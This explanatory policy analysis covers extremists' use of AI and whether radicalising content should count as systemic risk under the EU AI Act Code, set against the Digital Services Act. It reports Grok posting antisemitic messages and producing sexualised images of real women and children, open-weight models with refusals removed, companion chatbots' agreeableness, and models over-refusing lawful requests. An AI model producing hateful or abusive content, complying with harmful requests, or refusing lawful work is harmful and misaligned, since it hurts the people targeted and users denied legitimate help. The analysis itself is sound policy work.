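Sceptical terrorism researchers argue that AI makes some of extremists' existing activities more efficient but doesn't transform terrorism. They start from the idea of an "affordance", which is what a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its designer intended. A tool can seem to offer something it doesn't, as when a chatbot presents false information to a plotter as fact. So a list of what AI could do in principle is a poor guide to what terrorists will find worth using.

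Historically, terrorists have preferred tools that are cheap, available, reliable and simple. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. A failed experiment with a new weapon costs a group money and can expose its members, while familiar weapons work well enough. Plotters have also been able to research targets online for years. A chatbot may speed up that research, but it can't supply nerve, practical skill or a trustworthy accomplice, and untrained attackers often fail because they lack these.

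The sceptics' best argument about propaganda is that attention is limited. Generative AI makes content easier to produce for everyone, including advertisers, ordinary users and people working against terrorism, and the more content there is, the harder it is to get anyone to read a particular item. Jihadist groups also draw much of their authority from scripture and recognised scholars, so supporters may distrust AI-generated material. People ignore most of what they read, interpret the rest in light of what they already believe, and discuss it with people they know. On this view, radicalisation is a social process that nobody has shown how to automate.

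The sceptics also point to previous false alarms. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Politicians later warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but as of May 2026 no destructive cyberattack could be confidently attributed to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers turned to knives and vehicles, and used new technology mainly to publicise their attacks. Money and official attention spent on an imagined AI catastrophe cannot go to more ordinary counter-terrorism.

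Wells compares extremists with organised criminals, who have adopted AI much faster and use it for fraud, fake identities and sexual images, with clear results. Since many AI tools are free and easy to use, lack of money or skill can't fully explain why extremists lag behind. Moderation isn't a convincing explanation either, because platforms that fail to remove ordinary extremist material are unlikely to be catching nearly all AI-made material. Ideology and cautious, ageing leaderships may explain part of the gap. Wells also considers the simpler possibility that many groups find their existing methods good enough.

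Extremists may be catching up with cybercriminals in their use of AI. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, still puts them well behind, but describes people who belong to both groups and sell extremists AI tools for harassment and extortion. Supporters of anti-government movements have also shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This activity is more organised than the isolated experiments of 2023, though not very sophisticated.

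### The reply

Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of the sceptics' reasoning about what terrorists adopt, but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer mundane tools that are hard to detect, they should want an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Such a model is cheap, easy to use and adaptable. When it runs on a private computer, it needs no account, and no company can see the questions, keep a log or withdraw access.

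Broekaert and Clarke found a supporter on Islamic State's chat server recommending local models because they would not send questions to companies that "may report you to the feds". But models small enough for a home computer are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, and removing their refusals can make them worse at other tasks. Most publicly known individual cases involve ChatGPT or other mainstream products. This could mean that attackers don't bother with private models, or that investigators rarely hear about those who do.

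The second reply to the sceptics is that prosecutions lag behind use. A case that reaches court in 2026 may reflect what someone did in 2024 or 2025, and AI use enters the record only if there was an arrest and the use came to light. Tech Against Terrorism is also more worried about people who radicalise alone than about groups, and the sceptics' argument about scarce attention is weaker for people who are alone. A propaganda video competes with millions of others, but a companion chatbot already has its user's attention, and for a lonely person it may be part of the social process that the sceptics describe.

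A study by Antonia Juelich, published by a Cambridge University programme in July 2026, more directly challenges the idea that extremists have been slow to adopt AI. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram face to face in north-east Nigeria, over 57 interviews. Both main factions had used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews of past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former members, foreign operatives had trained them to use chatbots on laptops with software to hide their activity.

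Researchers had previously inferred such groups' AI use mainly from what they left online, where propaganda is easier to see than planning. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before people would talk to her about it. Her latest interviews took place in mid-2025, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Wells described adoption as largely experimental a few months after members of the group had told Juelich otherwise. France 24 also quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, who found that the interviews supported his own research.

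The study is strong evidence that one organisation used AI regularly, but weaker evidence of how this affected its attacks. Former members may exaggerate, misremember or credit a chatbot with improvements that came from practice or foreign trainers, and Boko Haram had killed thousands of people before ChatGPT existed. The sceptics could accept the whole account and still argue that AI only made the group more efficient at what it already did.

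### What evidence would separate the two views?

More examples of extremists using AI won't settle whether it changes the threat, because both sides expect them. Wells predicted in 2025 that AI would appear in more investigations simply because more people were using it. Comparing attackers' chatbot use with that of people of the same age and country would be more informative. If the attackers used chatbots no more than their peers, and mostly for things they could already do, the sceptics would have the stronger case. Records from seized devices could show whether a plotter had been stuck on a problem, whether he had failed to find the answer elsewhere, and whether the chatbot then solved it.

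The outcomes of attacks also help show whether AI changes the threat. CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. If so, a larger share of novices' plots should succeed, or novices should need less time to prepare. If success rates and preparation times stay on their earlier trends even as chatbot use becomes almost universal, AI is probably not helping attackers very much. Terrorist attacks are rare in most Western countries, so a modest change could take years to detect there. Conflict zones have more attacks, but their records are worse, and many other things change at once.

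To study how chatbots affect radicalisation, researchers would need to follow people's chatbot conversations and beliefs over months, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who didn't have such conversations. Even a large study might include nobody who became violent, so it would have to measure earlier steps, such as joining an extremist group or cutting off friends. Developers' logs hold much of the missing evidence, but they contain private conversations, and a company has little incentive to publish findings that its product helped an attacker. GNET (2026) argues that there is little or no integrated assessment of how terrorists use the most advanced models.

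The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The sceptics have been right about propaganda so far, since extremists have used AI to make plenty of material, but it has had little measurable effect. On planning, the Boko Haram interviews make it hard to defend "ad hoc and experimental" as a general description of how extremists use AI, though they don't show that AI has transformed planning. Modest gains in efficiency could still do serious harm. If AI made only one in fifty failed attacks succeed, the overall pattern of terrorism would look much the same, but some people would die who would otherwise have lived.

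## Should it count as a systemic risk, or do other laws cover it?

The Code's drafters never put hateful, violent or radicalising content among the risks that every signatory must assess. They said they kept that list short because they read the Act as limiting systemic risk to what the most capable models make possible, and because other EU laws deal better with much of the rest. Theirs is a fair reading of the Act's definition, though not the only one. The argument about other laws works well for posts on a large social network, but much less well for private conversations with a chatbot.

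### Where the drafts put it

The first draft of the Code of Practice appeared in November 2024. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, it listed the systemic risks as cyber offence, chemical, biological and other weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The treatment of sexual images was still undecided, and the EU AI Office's survey on the draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let participants explain in up to 500 characters how the list should address AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

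The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five mandatory risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. Illegal or otherwise harmful content, including CSAM and NCII, was on a separate list of additional risks. Signatories would "commit to considering" these, but could decide that they weren't systemic.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added the words "violent", "hateful" and "radicalising" to the list. The drafters put such content under risks to society as a whole, and CSAM and NCII under risks to fundamental rights, but they now headed the whole list "for potential consideration". They also dropped discrimination from the mandatory list, leaving the four risks that are still there. They explained that some of the risks they had considered for the mandatory list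 were serious but better addressed through the Act's rules on AI systems or through other laws, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

Discrimination lost its mandatory status, but critics who called this a downgrade were only partly right. Hateful content and CSAM had no mandatory status in the second draft, so they could lose only the firmer wording.

The final text restored some of that firmness. Signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they list candidate risks, and the word "potential" is gone. The drafters also added reach to the characteristics that count towards a systemic risk, and added capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights to the possible sources. These changes gave critics a better list of considerations, but the drafters also made a link to high-impact capabilities an explicit essential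 condition. That condition is hard for hateful content to meet, and the new wording makes it harder to avoid.

### Does the Act limit systemic risk to the frontier?

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it comes from capabilities at the frontier. The Code's chairs called this the "core component" of the Act's definition in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They had written the safety chapter for about five to fifteen companies, and also feared that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. GPT-3 could already imitate extremists in 2020, so ordinary hateful text looks clearly excluded on this reading.

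CDT Europe, the Brussels office of a digital-rights organisation, set out the broad reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It objected to a two-stage test in which a model must first qualify as one with systemic risk, and each risk must then be traced to the capabilities that set the model apart. An advanced model can spread an old harm much further because many products rely on the model. CDT pointed to the Act's preamble, under which systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

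A group that included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 made a similar case in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning*, published by CDT. Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act, including Parliament's rapporteur and representatives of the Spanish presidency of the Council, supported them in a separate letter published on 25 March 2025. They argued that a risk can be significant because of its reach or its foreseeable effects and needs no further narrowing.

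The wording of Article 3(65) favours the narrow reading, because it mentions reach only as one reason why a risk's impact might be significant. Reach can therefore satisfy the condition about impact, but it can't replace the condition about capabilities. The negotiators' letter does little to change this, because the EU's Court of Justice interprets the text that the legislature adopted and gives little weight to what negotiators meant if the text doesn't reflect it.

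Article 51 is harder to reconcile with the narrow reading. It allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities "or an impact" are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the number of users, and the annex presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. If the Commission designated a widely used but fairly ordinary model on this basis, and only frontier risks counted, the developer might have nothing to assess and the designation would be pointless. Courts usually avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect.

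The mandatory list is not perfectly consistent with a strict reading either. It includes harmful manipulation, although GPT-3 could write propaganda almost as persuasive as that written by humans. The drafters could reply that they meant something more demanding, such as strategic manipulation over a long conversation. That is a good reply, but if manipulation can qualify when described this narrowly, so can some radicalising uses, such as a model gradually radicalising a user over several weeks.

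CDT also argued that some risks to fundamental rights grow with capability, citing research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is evidence against the assumption that more capable models are automatically fairer. But it doesn't show that only the most capable models are prejudiced, and it concerns how a model judges people, not whether it will write propaganda about them.

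Neither CDT's paper nor the joint letter proposed making hateful or radicalising text a mandatory risk. They focused mainly on discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII. Their reasoning about reach would extend to hateful text, but also to nearly every harm that a popular product can cause, and a list that covers everything gives developers little guidance about what to test first. This is probably the best practical argument for the chairs' position. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open models, also objected to the risks selected in the third draft and wanted developers to be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

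### What the Digital Services Act covers

The DSA has rules for every service that hosts users' content, such as a duty to let people report illegal material. But only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, which explicitly include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights. As CDT pointed out, a model's developer therefore has this duty only if it also runs such a service. A developer that only sells other companies access to its model does not have the duty, however capable the model is.

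The Commission has since designated ChatGPT, along with Reddit and Roblox, as large enough for the DSA's extra rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone. The designation considerably weakens the claim that the DSA doesn't cover chatbots. But the law was written for services that show people other people's content, and how far its duties extend to private conversations that don't involve search is still untested. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Nomi, whose agreeableness worried the testers most, have not been designated.

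| What happens | Main law | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot publishes antisemitic posts on a very large platform | DSA and national hate-speech laws | Little, if the regulator acts |
| A user posts propaganda that a model wrote | DSA and the terrorist-content regulation | The model that wrote it |
| A companion chatbot privately encourages a plan to attack someone | Mostly national criminal and liability law | Any duty to assess the risk beforehand |
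| An app turns a photograph into a sexual image | The AI Act's ban of December 2026 and criminal law | Copies that people run privately |
| Someone plans an attack with a downloaded model | Criminal law, against the user | Any service that a regulator could supervise |

The DSA is strongest once content has reached the public. The third and fifth rows describe harm that may never appear on a platform, and terrorism researchers worry most about these cases. For a downloaded model, the developer's assessment before release may be the only chance to reduce the risk.

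Under Recital 118 of the AI Act's preamble, if a model is part of a very large platform that manages its risks under the DSA, the Act's duties for that model should be presumed fulfilled, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it relies on the platform having assessed the model.

### Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages in public replies to users. xAI deleted posts and apologised. It said that changes to the instructions given to the model, live for about 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The Commission later asked X about the episode under the DSA, but did not announce formal proceedings over it.

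If xAI's explanation is right, the July posts support the narrow reading, because the harm did not depend on any frontier capability. A few lines of instructions made a fairly normal chatbot produce antisemitic posts, and they could have done the same with a much weaker model. But an evaluation of the model could have measured how easily such instructions change its behaviour. Under the Code, developers should consider foreseeable surrounding software for this sort of reason, though only for risks they have already identified as systemic.

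The second scandal was much larger. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok altered photographs of real people on X, undressing women and children at users' request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 CSAM images. This figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days. The Center described the images as sexualised images of children, and some may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. From the same sample, it estimated that there were about three million sexualised images in total.

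On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. This was the obvious law to use because X was already a designated platform, the images were spreading there in public, and the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act offered much less at the time. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models, and the ban on tools that make such images was almost a year away.

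The case was still open in December 2026. X's separate €120 million fine under the DSA was for breaching transparency rules, and the United States is backing Elon Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Other authorities have used other laws. Ireland's data-protection regulator opened an inquiry into the images, and French prosecutors extended a criminal investigation of X to cover Holocaust denial after Grok wrote, in French, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection.

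Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA without mentioning Grok as a risk. She concluded that X should have assessed it, either as part of its own service or as a related system. X did assess CSAM, but focused mostly on checking users' ages and controlling minors' access. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its dissemination a low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

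This counts against the argument that the DSA handles such risks better. The law applied, the platform was one of the largest in Europe, and CSAM is indisputably illegal, yet the risk assessment missed the source of the problem. Vergnolle wants the existing rules enforced vigorously and doubts that adding new ones is the best way forward. Her evidence supports that for X, but it is less relevant to a chatbot with no social network attached, where the Commission may have no such rules to enforce.

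Grok's images also complicate the argument about capabilities. Weaker tools could already undress people in photographs, but Grok let anyone on a huge social network do it by typing a sentence and publish the result in the same place. Most of the harm came from this wider reach, as supporters of the broad reading would expect. But the reach came largely from the platform, and the DSA already regulates platforms.

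### Sexual images are an easier case

CSAM, which is illegal even to produce, deserves the most attention of anything in this category, and the amount is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Part of the increase could reflect where its analysts looked, but better searching can hardly explain most of such a large increase.

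Even so, making CSAM a mandatory systemic risk would miss many of the tools involved. Offenders have long altered open image models and run them on their own computers. The original Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known open models, was trained with less than a hundredth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The new ban on AI systems that generate these images suits the problem better, because it depends on what a system produces and which safeguards it has. Developers of very capable models can still help by cleaning their training data and testing image features before release.

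### What developers' own frameworks leave out

The most capable developers publish frameworks that explain which severe risks they track and how they will respond. Heath compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area. OpenAI's mentions terrorists, but only as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. All three companies prohibit terrorist use of their products in their usage policies, but those policies don't commit them to measuring the danger and deciding how much of it is too much, as a framework would.

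Appendix 1.1 of the EU Code names violent and radicalising content among the risks to consider, although Heath is right that terrorism has no category of its own. He concludes from the Code's four specified risks that the AI Office does not specifically govern terrorism and violent extremism, but his account needs correcting because it leaves out the appendix.

OpenAI has come closest to giving a reason for leaving such content out. The April 2025 version of its framework tracks a risk only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A knife attack or a large number of racist posts would fall below that severity threshold, and "net new" resembles the narrow reading of the Act. The same version also removed persuasion from the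 framework, leaving it to usage policies and other safeguards. These criteria are coherent for catastrophes, but the Act's definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a signatory can't substitute them for the Code's test.

Other companies' frameworks had similar gaps in early 2025. The signatories of CDT's joint letter reviewed the frameworks that the Code's drafters had cited as examples of existing practice, and concluded that all but one failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. Developers may do more in the confidential reports they send to the AI Office. The Code requires them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company that has decided hateful content isn't a systemic risk has little obligation to explain that decision publicly.

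### The free-expression objection

Making this category mandatory could also do harm. Much violent, hateful or radicalising material is lawful, and a developer that can be fined for allowing too much but not for refusing too often will tend to refuse lawful requests. This would hurt people such as historians, novelists, content moderators and former extremists trying to make sense of what they once believed. A developer that sells one model across the EU might also find it easiest to apply the strictest national law everywhere.

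Users would have little protection against this. When a platform removes a post under the DSA, it normally has to tell the user why, and the user can complain and take the dispute to an outside body. Someone whose question a model refuses has no comparable right under the Code, and may never know that the model used to answer it.

Appendix 1.1 partly answers the objection because it also lists freedom of expression, so a signatory that takes the list seriously should measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. But after initially considering both risks, a developer doesn't have to pursue either, and could pursue one and ignore the other. The second draft protected free expression more directly by expressly excluding its lawful exercise from the entry on illegal discrimination. The drafters could attach a similar exclusion to any future entry on extremist content.

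The objection has much less force against CSAM, which has no lawful version to protect. This helps explain why ARTICLE 19, which was founded to defend free expression, could sign CDT's joint letter. Practical help with an attack is closer to CSAM than to opinion in this respect, because a model can refuse to plan a stabbing and still discuss the ideas behind it. The drafters put all these things in one phrase, which makes the category look more uniform than it is.

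### Enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December the Commission had not announced any use of these powers over hateful, violent or radicalising content.

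Four months is a short time, and a case would be difficult to bring. The Commission would have to show that the risk was systemic, which would mean choosing between the narrow and broad readings and defending that choice in court. For some models, including the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts, it would also have to wait for the later deadline that applies to older models. A request for information would be much easier, because the AI Office would not have to settle the meaning of "systemic risk" first. It could ask each signatory how it considered this kind of content and why it reached its decision.
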